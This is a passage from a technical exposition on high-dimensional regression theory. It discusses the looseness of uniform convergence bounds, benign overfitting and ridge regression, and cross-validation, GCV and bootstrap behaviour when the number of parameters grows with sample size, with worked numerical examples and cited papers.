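The factor 2 comes from comparing the training data with a second, independent sample. This term goes to zero as the sample size grows if p is fixed, but not if p grows in proportion to the sample size. A more careful calculation of the complexity would not change this, because for Gaussian features the complexity itself converges to B√γ.

In logistic regression with s² = 5 and ten observations per parameter, the fitted vector has a length of about 2.8, so the bound on the gap is 1.8. This bound is useless here, because predicting 50% for every case has a loss of only log 2, or 0.69. We can find the true gap from the fixed-point equations. Each signed score moves from U to prox(U; b) when its observation enters the fit, and the curvature of the logistic loss is at most ¼. The gap is therefore between γe²/b and γe²(1/b + 1/8), which in this example is between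 0.117 and 0.130.

The true gap is roughly proportional to p/n, and the bound to √(p/n). Even with B = s, the bound requires about 2,000 observations per parameter to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1, when about 12 are actually enough to achieve it. Local versions of the bound, which cover only parameter vectors near the best one, give the correct order, p/n, but usually not the correct constant.

### How many observations does least squares need?

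For Gaussian features, the excess risk of least squares is σ²p/(n − p − 1). To bring it down to εσ², one needs

n = p(1 + 1/ε) + 1

observations, whereas the classical formula σ²p/n gives n = p/ε. The difference is always about p observations. This hardly matters for an ambitious target but doubles the sample size for a modest one:

| Target excess risk | Classical sample size | Required sample size | Excess risk at the classical size |
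| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01σ² | 100p | 101p | 0.0101σ² |
| 0.1σ² | 10p | 11p | 0.11σ² |
| 0.5σ² | 2p | 3p | 1.0σ² |
| σ² | p | 2p | infinite |

Mourtada's lower bound for the worst-case excess risk, σ²p/(n − p + 1), also gives a minimum sample size. When the linear model is correct and nothing is known about β₀, every estimator needs at least p(1 + 1/ε) − 1 observations, whatever the distribution of the features. For Gaussian features, this minimum is within two observations of the number needed. Other features can require more, as in the earlier example where all the features are zero in a random half of the observations and least squares needs about p(2 + 1/ε).

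For least squares, fixed-dimension theory is accurate when there are many observations per parameter. Its value for the excess risk is 1 − γ times the exact one, an underestimate of less than 10% once n exceeds 10p.

Other estimators can need far more data before the classical formula is accurate, so a rule of thumb such as ten observations per parameter is not safe for every loss. For least absolute deviations with double-exponential errors, the true excess risk is 70% above the classical value at ten observations per parameter. Solving the two equations for smaller γ gives a gap of 18% at a hundred observations per parameter, and the gap falls below 10% only at about 300. The gap closes slowly because the variance of this estimator depends on the height of the error density at zero, where the double-exponential density has a sharp peak. The extra noise eZ blurs the peak and lowers it by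 an amount proportional to e, which shrinks only like √γ.

### The case against uniform convergence

Uniform convergence is harder to use when the model fits noisy training data exactly. The training error is then zero, so the complexity term must account for the whole test error. Any set containing the model must also be rich enough to fit noise.

Even shrinking the set to only the models that the algorithm produces can fail, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) show in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. In their linear example, each input has a few signal features, equal to 2yu for a fixed vector u with ‖u‖² = 1/n, and D noise features, independent Gaussians with variance 32/D. One gradient step from zero gives the classifier Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the averaging rule that was optimal for two Gaussian classes.

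With D = 400n, its signed scores are as follows:

- On a new case, the signal contributes 4 and the noise features add a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1.6, so the classifier is wrong 0.6% of the time.
- On a training case, the noise features also contribute their own squared length, about 32. The score is about 36, and the training error is zero.
- If we reverse the sign of the noise features in every training case, the score becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets all of these cases wrong.

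The reversed data set is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a fraction δ of all data sets, but these must be the same for every classifier. If δ ≤ 1/4, then for at least half of all data sets, neither the data set nor its reversed version is excluded. A classifier trained on one of these has test error near 0 and error 1 on the reversed data. A two-sided bound must be at least as large as this difference, so it is close to 1 and guarantees nothing. In Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem, D/n can grow like log n.

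They also found the effect in a trained network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units. The two classes lay on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network's test error fell roughly as 1/√n, but when they moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label, the network misclassified all of them. In a separate MNIST experiment, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two published bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68 because the weight norms in them increased with the sample size.

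This does not contradict the classical theorems on uniform convergence. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence is necessary for a class to be learnable in the usual settings, but may not explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution.

Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, point out a limit of the argument. In that argument, the bound fails because a good classifier has high error on an unusual sample. To guarantee good performance, one need only show that bad classifiers rarely have low error on the sample, and a one-sided bound could do that.

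They prove a different negative result, which applies however the bound is proved. It covers any bound on the excess risk of the minimum-norm solution that uses only the fitted vector, n and δ, holds for a broad class of light-tailed distributions, and does not get much worse when the sample grows by up to a factor of two. For any such bound, there are distributions with Gaussian features for which the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most n the bound exceeds a positive constant at least half the time.

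Their proof compares two populations:

1. In the first, the features are continuous, and no training case ever occurs again.
2. The second is a finite pool, only a constant factor larger than the sample. A fixed share of it therefore appears in the training data, and there the fitted model repeats the noise that it has memorised. Its excess risk stays above a constant.

With suitable noise and a random sample size, the fitted vectors have the same distribution for both populations. If an input occurs several times in the training data, the fit depends only on its average response. A bound that uses only the fitted vector can't distinguish the two populations, so it has to be large for both. The construction has about n² features, so it is far outside the fixed-ratio regime.

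### The exact size of the gap

How loose uniform convergence is can also be computed. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, do this for squared loss and a response that is linear in d inputs. They compare three quantities:

- the largest difference between test and training error over a ball ‖β‖² ≤ A;
- the largest test error among vectors in the ball that fit the data exactly;
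- the test error of the minimum-norm solution.

They set A to a constant multiple, such as 1.5, of the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution. All three quantities have limits when the numbers of observations, features and inputs grow in proportion. After the number of features per input has also gone to infinity, they depend on n/d as follows when n/d is large:

| Quantity | No noise | With noise, minus the noise variance |
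| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform bound over the ball | (n/d)^(−1/2) | (n/d)^(1/2) |
| Worst exact fit in the ball | (n/d)^(−1) | constant |
| Minimum-norm solution | (n/d)^(−2) | (n/d)^(−1) |

With noise, the uniform bound gets worse with more data, because it is roughly proportional to A/√(n/d) and the squared norm needed to fit the noise grows in proportion to n/d. The bound stops growing if it covers only vectors that fit the data exactly. Without noise, all three quantities go to zero, but at different rates.

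As the number of features N increases, all three quantities approach their limits at the rate 1/N, so both bounds, including the uniform one, correctly imply that more features lower the error.

The theorem assumes two properties of certain random matrices that Yang and colleagues expect to hold but do not prove. They found the exponents by fitting lines to numerical values of their formulas. Simulations with 500 features, 300 observations and 200 inputs agreed with the formulas for the two bounds.

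### Sharp bounds for exact fits

The second row of the table suggests a reply to the critics, which is to require the bound to hold only for vectors with zero training error. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, prove such a bound for linear regression with Gaussian features. With high probability, every β with ‖β‖ ≤ B that fits the data exactly satisfies

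test error ≤ (1 + a small term) × B² tr(Σ)/n,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the feature variances. Earlier theory gave bounds of nearly this form for general data, but with a large constant and logarithmic factors. The constant matters because the aim is to show that the test error approaches σ², and a bound of 2σ² would not do that.

The proof needs only the one-sided part of Gordon's comparison. Write w = Σ^(1/2)(β − β₀) and let Z be the matrix of standardised features, so that an exact fit means Zw = ε. Gordon's inequality replaces Z by two standard Gaussian vectors, g of length n and h of length p, and the condition for an exact fit becomes

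‖‖w‖g − ε‖ ≤ hᵀw.

The square of the left side is close to n(‖w‖² + σ²), which is n times the test error. The right side is at most about B√tr(Σ), because the part involving β₀ is comparatively small. Squaring and dividing by n gives the bound. The argument doesn't use convexity, so it also works for other compact sets of coefficient vectors.

We can check how sharp this is at a fixed ratio. For uncorrelated features with variance one, tr(Σ)/n tends to γ, and the squared norm of the minimum-norm solution tends to s²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). The bound is therefore s² + σ²γ/(γ − 1), which exceeds the true test error by exactly s²/γ. For s² = σ² = 1:

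| γ | Squared norm | True test error | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 10.91 | 11.09 | 12.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 2.05 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 2.01 | 2.11 |

The bound reproduces the double-descent peak. The remaining difference arises because hᵀβ is largest when β is perpendicular to the signal, while the minimum-norm solution has a component β₀/γ along the signal. That component has squared length s²/γ², and multiplying by γ gives s²/γ.

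The formula also accounts for part of the constant in the middle row of the random-feature table. Because the bound is proportional to B², a ball with 1.5 times the necessary squared radius should contain exact fits with a test error of about 1.5σ². Koehler and colleagues make the same point about balls that are larger than necessary by a constant factor.

Their result is compatible with that of Bartlett and Long, who rule out bounds on the excess risk that use neither the training error nor the noise level. The new bound uses the fact that the training error is zero, and it applies to the test error. Obtaining the excess risk requires subtracting the noise level σ², which is unknown.

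### When fitting noise costs nothing

Combining the norm bound with an estimate of the norm of the minimum-norm solution shows when its excess risk vanishes. Split the directions of the feature space into a few with high variance and a large remainder, or tail. Koehler and colleagues show that the test error tends to σ² if

- the number of high-variance directions is small compared with n;
- ‖β₀‖² times the total variance of the tail is small compared with n;
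- the effective rank of the tail is large compared with n.

The effective rank is (Σⱼ aⱼ)²/Σⱼ aⱼ², where the aⱼ are the variances in the tail. It equals the number of tail directions when they all have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. These conditions slightly extend earlier ones by Bartlett and coauthors, who called the phenomenon "benign overfitting".

Since the effective rank is never more than p, the third condition requires p/n to go to infinity. The conditions therefore cannot all hold at a fixed ratio, and fitting the noise adds error that does not vanish as n and p grow. This error can still be small. In the earlier example with 1,000 observations and 10,000 features, the excess risk was 0.055 and the noise variance was 0.25.

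That example also shows how much looser a guarantee for finite n can be than the limit. With the total variance of all the features, the norm bound on the test error is about 2.9, which is worse than the 1.25 from predicting zero. Splitting off the 100 high-variance directions reduces the bound's leading term to 0.26. This is less than the true test error of 0.305, so the leading term is not an upper bound without the correction factor. Koehler and colleagues prove only that a constant in this factor is at most 66. With that value, their theorem would require more than 400,000 observations.

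For the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, the corresponding conditions are much harder to meet. In one example, with a few useful features and many irrelevant ones, the error tends to σ² if log p grows faster than n.

### Ridge regression without a fixed ratio

For ridge regression there are finite-sample results that do not require p and n to be proportional. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, again split the feature space into k high-variance directions and a tail. Let T be the total variance of the tail and let a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … be the variances. Up to constants, their bounds are:

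- variance: σ²[k/n + n Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ aⱼ²/(nλ + T)²];
- squared bias: Σⱼ₍ⱼ>ₖ₎ aⱼβⱼ² + (λ + T/n)² Σⱼ₍ⱼ≤ₖ₎ βⱼ²/aⱼ.

The tail acts on the other directions like an additional ridge penalty of T/n, while any signal in the tail is lost. In the example with 10,000 features, setting all the constants to 1 and k to 100 gives an excess risk of 0.050, close to the exact formula's 0.055. The theorem does not guarantee this accuracy, because its constants are unspecified. It covers dependent features, provided they are light-tailed and the condition number of a certain matrix stays bounded. Under further assumptions, including independent features, Tsigler and Bartlett prove lower bounds of the same order.

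Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, remove the unspecified constants. They show that the ridge formula for correlated features, with its effective penalty μ, is accurate up to a factor close to 1 even when p is much larger than n or infinite. In their example of a data set with 1,000 observations and 50 features, the same formula applies whether one treats p as fixed, as proportional to n, or as growing like n^(2/3). For least squares, it gives σ²p/(n − p), or 0.0526σ². The exact expected value is 0.0527σ² for Gaussian features, and the classical value is 0.05σ².

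Earlier error bounds for this formula were additive, so they were uninformative when the excess risk was smaller than the error term. With a multiplicative error, the formula remains useful as the risk goes to zero. When p and n are proportional and λ is bounded away from zero, the relative error is close to order 1/n for the variance and 1/√n for the bias.

The guarantee is much weaker for the minimum-norm solution, with relative errors of order n^(−1/14) for the variance and n^(−1/28) for the bias. At n = 1,000 these powers are 0.61 and 0.78, before any constants. Cheng and Montanari do not expect these rates to be the best possible, and in their simulations the formula was accurate well beyond what they could prove.

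The theory also gives exact constants for problems with infinitely many features. Suppose the j-th variance is j^(−α), with α > 1, and the penalty is a constant times n^(−α). Under a condition on how fast the true coefficients decay, the bias vanishes as n grows, but the variance converges to a positive limit. As the constant in the penalty goes to zero, this limit approaches σ²(α − 1). With α = 1.5, fitting the noise almost exactly adds half the noise variance to the test error, however large the sample. If the variances instead fall like 1/j, with an extra logarithmic factor to keep their sum finite, the added error vanishes, but only at the rate 1/log n.

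### What each kind of result guarantees

| Result | Features | Estimators | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rademacher bound | any distribution with a given mean squared length | every β with ‖β‖ ≤ B | upper bound, of order √γ |
| Norm bound for exact fits | Gaussian, any covariance | every exact fit with ‖β‖ ≤ B | upper bound, leading constant 1 |
| Eigenvalue bounds for ridge | light tails, any p | ridge regression | correct order |
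| Dimension-free ridge formula | light tails and concentration, any p | ridge regression | relative error tends to zero |
| Fixed-ratio limit | Gaussian, or a universality theorem | one estimator at a time, many losses and penalties | exact in the limit |

A bound can be loose because of its proof, but some looseness is unavoidable when a bound covers many distributions. In the example where a random half of the observations had all features equal to zero, the excess risk of least squares at γ = 0.4 was three times its value for Gaussian features with the same covariance. Any bound that covers both cases and depends only on this covariance, σ², n and p is therefore at least three times the exact value for Gaussian features. If so many observations are zero that fewer than p informative ones remain, least squares has no unique solution, so no finite bound can cover every distribution with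 this covariance.

In return, the Rademacher bound does not require the model to be right. It holds for any relationship between x and y and for any algorithm that stays in the ball, even one that stops before reaching the minimum. But like the sparse rates for the lasso, it is not enough for comparing methods or choosing λ, which requires an exact limit and data that resemble the limit's model. Maleki and colleagues (2026) list extending such limits beyond Gaussian features as an open problem.

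### Exact uniform results

Computing a uniform quantity exactly combines the two approaches. The results on local minima in the previous section do this by giving the errors of all local minima in a region at once. Montanari and Zhou study a more general object, the set of possible joint distributions of the n training pairs (yᵢ, xᵢᵀβ). They assume Gaussian features and let β be any vector of length one, including one that depends on the data.

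One way to describe this set is to find, for every function h, the largest value over β of

(1/n) Σᵢ h(yᵢ, xᵢᵀβ).

If the yᵢ are random signs and h(y, z) = yz, this maximum is the Rademacher complexity, √γ. If h is minus the loss, it gives the smallest possible training error. Fixing the inner product of β with β₀ also fixes the test error. The maximum then gives the lowest training error among vectors with that test error, and hence the most that such a vector can overfit.

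In general, only the conjectured replica formula from the previous section gives these maxima. Montanari and Zhou's theorem describes the distributions that their two-stage algorithm can reach. A classical uniform bound must hold for every β in the set, including vectors that fit the noise extremely well but that no fast algorithm would find.

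## Estimating test error and uncertainty from one data set

Computing the test error from the fixed-point equations requires the noise distribution, the signal strength and sometimes the distribution of the coefficients, none of which an analyst knows. But quantities that average over many observations or coefficients, including the test error, still converge even when the data cannot determine the coefficient vector.

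### Cross-validation at the wrong ratio

K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K parts, fits the model K times, each time without one part, and averages the loss on the omitted parts. Each fit uses a fraction 1 − 1/K of the observations. When p is fixed and n is large, this hardly changes the error. At a fixed ratio it raises γ to γK/(K − 1), so cross-validation estimates the error of a harder problem. For least squares at γ = 0.5, the true test error is 2σ²:

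| Method | Ratio during training | Estimated test error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-fold | 1 | infinite |
| Five-fold | 0.625 | 2.67σ² |
| Ten-fold | 0.556 | 2.25σ² |
| Leave-one-out | 0.5 | 2.00σ² |

Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, measured the same upward bias for the lasso with 250 observations and 1,000 features. The bias shrank as they raised the number of folds, K, from 3 to 10, and was smallest for leave-one-out.

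The bias matters less for choosing a penalty, provided the penalty is on the right scale. For ridge regression with uncorrelated features, the best λ is σ²γ/s² when the objective contains the average loss, so five-fold cross-validation picks a value 25% too high. If the objective contains the sum of the losses instead, the best weight is σ²p/s², which does not depend on n, so five-fold cross-validation estimates the right value.

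### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out cross-validation seems to require n fits. For least squares one is enough, because the error in predicting yᵢ from the other observations is exactly rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where rᵢ is the ordinary residual and hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. For other losses, Rahnama Rad and Maleki start from the full fit and take one Newton step towards each leave-one-out fit. In the notation of the section on robust regression, this gives

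eᵢ ≈ rᵢ + bᵢψ(rᵢ), with bᵢ = xᵢᵀH₋ᵢ⁻¹xᵢ,

which is the familiar relation rᵢ = prox(eᵢ; b) solved for eᵢ. Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, including the penalty. By the Sherman–Morrison formula, inverting H once gives all n values of bᵢ. For the lasso, H includes only the columns of the selected features. *Consistent Risk Estimation in Moderately High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2019) uses the same approximation for linear regression with a general loss.

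Two results together justify approximate leave-one-out. Rahnama Rad and Maleki prove that the difference between exact and approximate leave-one-out vanishes when n and p grow in proportion. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error* (Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki, 2020) shows that exact leave-one-out estimates the test error with a mean squared error of order 1/n. Its main theorem requires independent observations, a smooth convex loss with bounded slope, and an objective whose curvature stays above a positive constant, which a ridge penalty guarantees, but it doesn't require Gaussian features or sparse coefficients.

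A leave-one-out score xᵢᵀβ̂₋ᵢ has nearly the same distribution as the score of a new case, so one can use these scores to estimate any measure of performance. They also help correct the overconfidence of logistic regression. A logistic regression of the responses on the leave-one-out scores, with a single coefficient, estimates the factor by which to shrink the predictions.

### Generalised cross-validation

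Generalised cross-validation (GCV) replaces every hᵢ by the average df/n, where df, the effective degrees of freedom, is the sum of the derivatives of the fitted values with respect to their own responses:

GCV = training error/(1 − df/n)².

For least squares, df = p. The training error tends to σ²(1 − γ), so GCV tends to σ²/(1 − γ), which is the test error. For the lasso, df is the number k of selected features. In the lasso section's worked example, the training error was 0.173 and k/n was 0.297, so GCV is 0.350, which also matches the test error.

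The estimate is also reasonable in small samples. In the earlier study with 50 participants and 40 variables, the expected test error of least squares is 5.4σ² for Gaussian features. GCV averages 5σ² and leave-one-out averages 6σ². Five-fold cross-validation has an infinite expected value because it trains on only 40 participants. But a single estimate is noisy. With Gaussian noise, GCV has a relative standard deviation of √(2/(n − p)), which is 45% here and 6% with 1,000 observations of 500 features.

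Averaging the hᵢ is harmless only if they are nearly equal. In the earlier example, where all the features are zero in a random half of the observations, the true test error is 3σ² when γ = 0.4, but GCV still gives σ²/(1 − γ), or 1.67σ². Leave-one-out gives the correct value because hᵢ is 0 in one half of the data and about 0.8 in the other, so the mean squared errors are σ² and 5σ², which average to 3σ². Leave-one-out is therefore safer when some observations might be more extreme than others in all their features.

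### Robust losses

If the errors have infinite variance, the squared test error is infinite and cross-validation with squared error does not converge. The excess risk can still be finite, and Bellec (2020), in *Out-of-sample error estimation for M-estimators with convex penalty*, estimates it directly. For the Huber loss with a lasso penalty, let ψ be the vector of values ψ(rᵢ), m the number of observations in the quadratic part of the loss, and k the number of selected features. Then

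excess risk ≈ [(2k − p)‖ψ‖² + ‖Σ^(−1/2)Xᵀψ‖²]/(m − k)².

For other losses and penalties, df replaces k in the numerator, and the sum of the derivatives of ψ(rᵢ) with respect to yᵢ replaces m − k.

Without a penalty, Xᵀψ = 0 and k = p, so the estimate reduces to p‖ψ‖²/(m − p)². This is the corrected version of Huber's variance formula from the section on robust regression, with averages over the data in place of expectations. The analyst does not need to know the error distribution or solve any equations.

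Bellec proves that the relative error is of order 1/√n for Gaussian features with any invertible covariance and losses whose slope changes at a bounded rate. The theorem also needs one of the following:

- a strongly convex penalty;
- a strongly convex loss and p < n;
- the lasso with Gaussian noise, sufficiently sparse coefficients and a prescribed λ;
- the Huber loss with a lasso penalty, sparse coefficients and few corrupted observations.

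### Bagged estimators

Bagging fits the same kind of model to several random subsamples and averages the results. *Corrected generalized cross-validation for finite ensembles of penalized estimators* (2023) shows that GCV fails for such averages of penalised least-squares fits, for any finite number of fits above one, and derives a correction.

Dividing the training error by (1 − γ)² can give a biased estimate of test error when least-squares fits are averaged. Suppose γ = 0.25 and we average two fits, each trained on a different half of the data. Each fit has a ratio of 0.5 and an excess risk of σ², and their errors are independent, so the average has a test error of 1.5σ². Each observation was used to train only one of the fits. That fit's residual is half the error it would make if the observation were left out, while the other fit's residual is its full prediction error. The training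 error of the average is therefore 0.875σ². Dividing by (1 − 0.25)² gives 1.56σ², which overstates the excess risk by 11%. Doubling the residual of the fit trained on the observation, before averaging, removes the bias.

Koriyama, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators*, construct a consistent risk estimate for averages of fits with different losses, penalties and subsample sizes. They assume a linear model with independent Gaussian features of equal variance, convex penalties, and convex losses whose derivative changes at a bounded rate. The estimate can be used to choose the subsample size and λ together. In their examples with the lasso and Huber losses, this can give a lower error than tuning λ alone on the full data.

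### Why bootstraps fail in opposite directions

For a single coefficient, the usual least-squares standard error remains valid at any γ below 1, as long as the estimate of σ² divides by n − p. For other losses, analysts often use a bootstrap, which refits the model to artificial data sets and records how much the coefficient varies. The residual bootstrap keeps the features and adds noise drawn from the residuals to the fitted values. The pairs bootstrap draws n whole observations with replacement.

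El Karoui and Purdom (2016) tested both in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, using n = 500, Gaussian features, Gaussian noise and 1,000 simulated data sets per setting. The table gives the percentage of nominal 95% intervals that missed the true coefficient. This percentage should be 5.

| Loss | Bootstrap | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared | residual | 6.0 | 9.8 | 18.8 |
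| Squared | pairs | 5.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Huber | residual | 6.8 | 9.0 | 19.8 |
| Huber | pairs | 4.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Absolute | residual | 11.3 | 13.7 | 21.0 |
| Absolute | pairs | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The residual bootstrap uses too little noise. For least squares, the residuals have variance σ²(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.5 the intervals are 29% too short. A normal interval shortened by that much misses 17% of the time, close to the simulated rate. Dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) fixes this for squared loss. A similar standard correction for the Huber loss did not help, because the residual is then a nonlinear function of the noise plus the extra Gaussian term.

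El Karoui and Purdom instead draw from the leave-one-out errors, rescaled to match the noise variance estimated by least squares. With double-exponential errors, the resulting intervals for the Huber and absolute losses missed between 2.6% and 5.4% of the time at every ratio from 0.01 to 0.5. This works better than one might expect, since the leave-one-out errors are not distributed like the noise. The two distributions are close when γ is small. For smooth losses, they prove that the risk depends on the noise only through its variance as γ approaches 1.

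The pairs bootstrap instead overestimates the variance of the coefficients, because it refits the model to too few distinct observations. A resample of size n contains about 63% of the original observations, so γ = 0.5 parameters per observation becomes 0.79 per distinct observation. El Karoui and Purdom's formula for least squares gives an overestimate by a factor of 1.3 at γ = 0.3 and 2.9 at γ = 0.5. Above γ ≈ 0.63, the least-squares refits have no unique solution.

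The jackknife, which estimates the variance from how the coefficients change when each observation is left out in turn, is also too conservative. For least squares, leaving out observation i changes β̂ by (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢeᵢ. Summing the squares of these changes gives the usual variance formula, but with σ² replaced by the variance of eᵢ, which is σ²/(1 − γ). The jackknife therefore overstates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). For the absolute loss, the median overestimate was fourteenfold at γ = 0.5.

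Giving the observations less variable weights can correct the pairs bootstrap, but the right weights depend on γ and on the distribution of the features. At γ = 0.5, the correct weights are a weighted average of the usual random counts, with a share of 0.92, and a constant. A share of 0.95 makes the variance about 30% too large. In fixed dimension, the bootstrap is appealing because it works without a model of the data, but no known version does so when dimension grows in proportion to sample size.

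### Removing the bias of a penalty

A penalised estimate is also biased, so an interval needs a new centre as well as a width. For the lasso, the debiased estimator mentioned earlier provides both, and we can derive it from the leave-one-out relation. Let the features be independent with variance one, and multiply the residuals by feature j. Since each residual is about 1 − k/n times the corresponding prediction error,

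Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ ≈ (1 − k/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ[εᵢ − xᵢᵀ(β̂₋ᵢ − β₀)].

The vector xᵢ is independent of β̂₋ᵢ, and its entries are uncorrelated. Each of the n terms in the last sum therefore has a mean close to β₀ⱼ − β̂ⱼ, and the right side is (n − k)(β₀ⱼ − β̂ⱼ) plus noise. Dividing by n − k and adding β̂ⱼ cancels the bias:

β̂ⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢⱼrᵢ/(n − k) ≈ β₀ⱼ + noise.

The noise is approximately normal with standard error ‖r‖/(n − k), where r is the vector of residuals. The terms of the sum are weakly dependent, and most of a proof consists of controlling this dependence.

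The classical one-step correction divides by n instead of n − k, which leaves a fraction k/n of the bias uncorrected, or 30% in the lasso example. The correction is adequate only when the model selects few features compared with n.

The standard error equals √(GCV/n), so a fit that predicts better also gives shorter intervals. When γ = 0.5 and 5% of the coefficients are nonzero, the lasso with the best λ has a test error of at most 1.11σ², by the worst-case formula in the lasso section. Least squares has a test error of 2σ², so the lasso's intervals are at least 25% shorter.

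For correlated features, the correction uses the j-th entry of Σ⁻¹xᵢ in place of xᵢⱼ, because this entry is uncorrelated with all the features except feature j. The standard error is multiplied by √((Σ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ). For penalties other than the lasso, df replaces k.

Bellec, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Asymptotic normality of robust M-estimators with convex penalty*, review the conditions for these results. With Gaussian features, the lasso version holds when s, the number of nonzero coefficients, is at most of order n/log(p/s). They extend the method to the Huber loss and smoothed versions of it, with any strongly convex penalty. For the Huber loss, the correction replaces rᵢ with ψ(rᵢ) and n − k with m − df, so observations in the linear part of the loss no longer count towards the sample size.

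These guarantees hold for most but not all coefficients. Bellec (2022), in *Observable adjustments in single-index models for regularized M-estimators with bounded p/n*, notes that for the lasso, the variance estimate can be wrong for certain coefficients.

### When the model for the response is unknown

The same paper covers single-index models, in which the response depends on the features only through one weighted sum, xᵀw, and the form of this dependence is unknown. Linear, logistic and Poisson regression are examples. We cannot determine the scale or sign of w from the data, so we let xᵀw have variance one and ask how well β̂ matches the direction of w.

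Without a penalty, the answer takes two steps. Write the score of a new case as a·xᵀw plus an independent error of variance e². Let ℓ′ᵢ and ℓ″ᵢ be the derivatives of the loss at the fitted score of observation i, and hᵢ = ℓ″ᵢxᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ. Bellec's estimates then simplify to

- e² ≈ (p/n) × average of ℓ′ᵢ² ÷ (average of ℓ″ᵢ(1 − hᵢ))²;
- a² ≈ mean squared leave-one-out score − e².

In the earlier logistic example with n = 4000, p = 800 and s² = 5, the fixed-point equations give a mean squared leave-one-out score of about 15.7 and an e² of 4.5. So a² is 11.2, and the correlation between the fitted and true scores is √(11.2/15.7), or 0.85. An analyst can compute this correlation without knowing s or assuming that the logistic model is correct.

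Sur and Candès's correction for inflated coefficients, like the rescaled likelihood-ratio test, relies on the logistic model being correct, but it recovers the size of the effects, whereas Bellec's method recovers only their relative sizes. Dividing β̂ⱼ and its standard error by a gives an approximate 95% interval for wⱼ, up to the common sign. With a penalty, the formulas are longer and β̂ⱼ needs the bias correction first. One can also compare several combinations of loss and penalty and keep the one with the highest estimated correlation.

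The proofs assume Gaussian features. They also require either a strongly convex penalty or, for p < n, no penalty and a smooth loss with bounded slope. With a strongly convex penalty, the intervals can fail for a number of coefficients of order slightly above √p. Tests of whether a coefficient is zero can fail for only a bounded number. In Bellec's simulations, the normal approximation held equally well for linear, logistic, Poisson and noiseless sign responses.

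### A central limit theorem without Gaussian features

*A Central Limit Theorem for Regularized M-Estimators* (Louart, August 2026) drops the assumption of Gaussian features. The observations must be independent, but they can have different distributions and strongly dependent features. Each must satisfy a Poincaré inequality, the condition from the section on non-Gaussian features. If the variance of √n·uᵀβ̂ does not vanish for a fixed direction u, then by the theorem uᵀβ̂ is approximately standard normal after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

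The proof compares the estimator with its leave-one-out versions. Removing one observation must change √n·uᵀβ̂ only slightly, and the size of these changes must not fluctuate much. To check the second condition, Louart needs a second-order expansion of each change, which is why the theorem requires a quadratic penalty and a very smooth loss. The curvature of the loss must also stay between two positive constants. Squared loss meets this condition, but the logistic and Huber losses do not, since their curvature falls to zero.

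The main theorem bounds the distance to the normal distribution by a constant times (log n)¹³/√n, while the abstract states the weaker rate (log n)⁷/n^(1/4). Neither is informative at realistic sample sizes. Even with a constant of 1, the first bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10⁵⁴. The theorem establishes that the limit is normal, but its logarithmic factors are probably a poor guide to how accurate the normal approximation actually is.

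The theorem also does not yet give confidence intervals for β₀, because the normal distribution is centred on the mean of β̂, which the penalty shifts away from β₀, and because the theorem bounds the variance without estimating it. Removing the bias as in the Gaussian case would need a separate proof.

### Signal strength and the cost of an unknown covariance

The vector that is zero everywhere is also an estimator, and its excess risk is the signal strength s² = β₀ᵀΣβ₀. Putting it into Bellec's formula for the excess risk gives

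s² ≈ [‖Σ^(−1/2)Xᵀy‖² − p‖y‖²]/n².

We can check this for Σ = I. Each entry of Xᵀy/n equals the true coefficient plus noise of variance about (s² + σ²)/n, so the squared length of Xᵀy/n is about s² + γ(s² + σ²). Since ‖y‖²/n is close to s² + σ², subtracting γ‖y‖²/n leaves about s². Subtracting this estimate of s² from ‖y‖²/n then gives about σ².

This works for p > n and does not assume sparsity. With 1,000 observations of 2,000 features and no signal, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.063σ². A true signal strength of 0.2σ² would usually be distinguishable from zero, even though the best ridge estimator would capture only 8% of it. One can therefore establish that the features jointly predict the response without being able to make useful predictions. Maleki and colleagues say the most accurate way to estimate such summaries is still unknown.

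The formula needs Σ, and ignoring correlations between features can distort the estimate of s² badly. If every feature has variance 1 and the identity matrix is used for Σ, the estimate converges to β₀ᵀΣ²β₀. Suppose the features come in pairs with a correlation of 0.5. The estimate is then 50% too high if the two coefficients in each pair are equal, and 50% too low if they are equal in size but opposite in sign.

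The sample covariance is a poor substitute because its eigenvalues stay spread out when dimension and sample size grow at a fixed ratio γ. Using it in the formula gives (1 − γ)s² for γ < 1, and it has no inverse for γ > 1.

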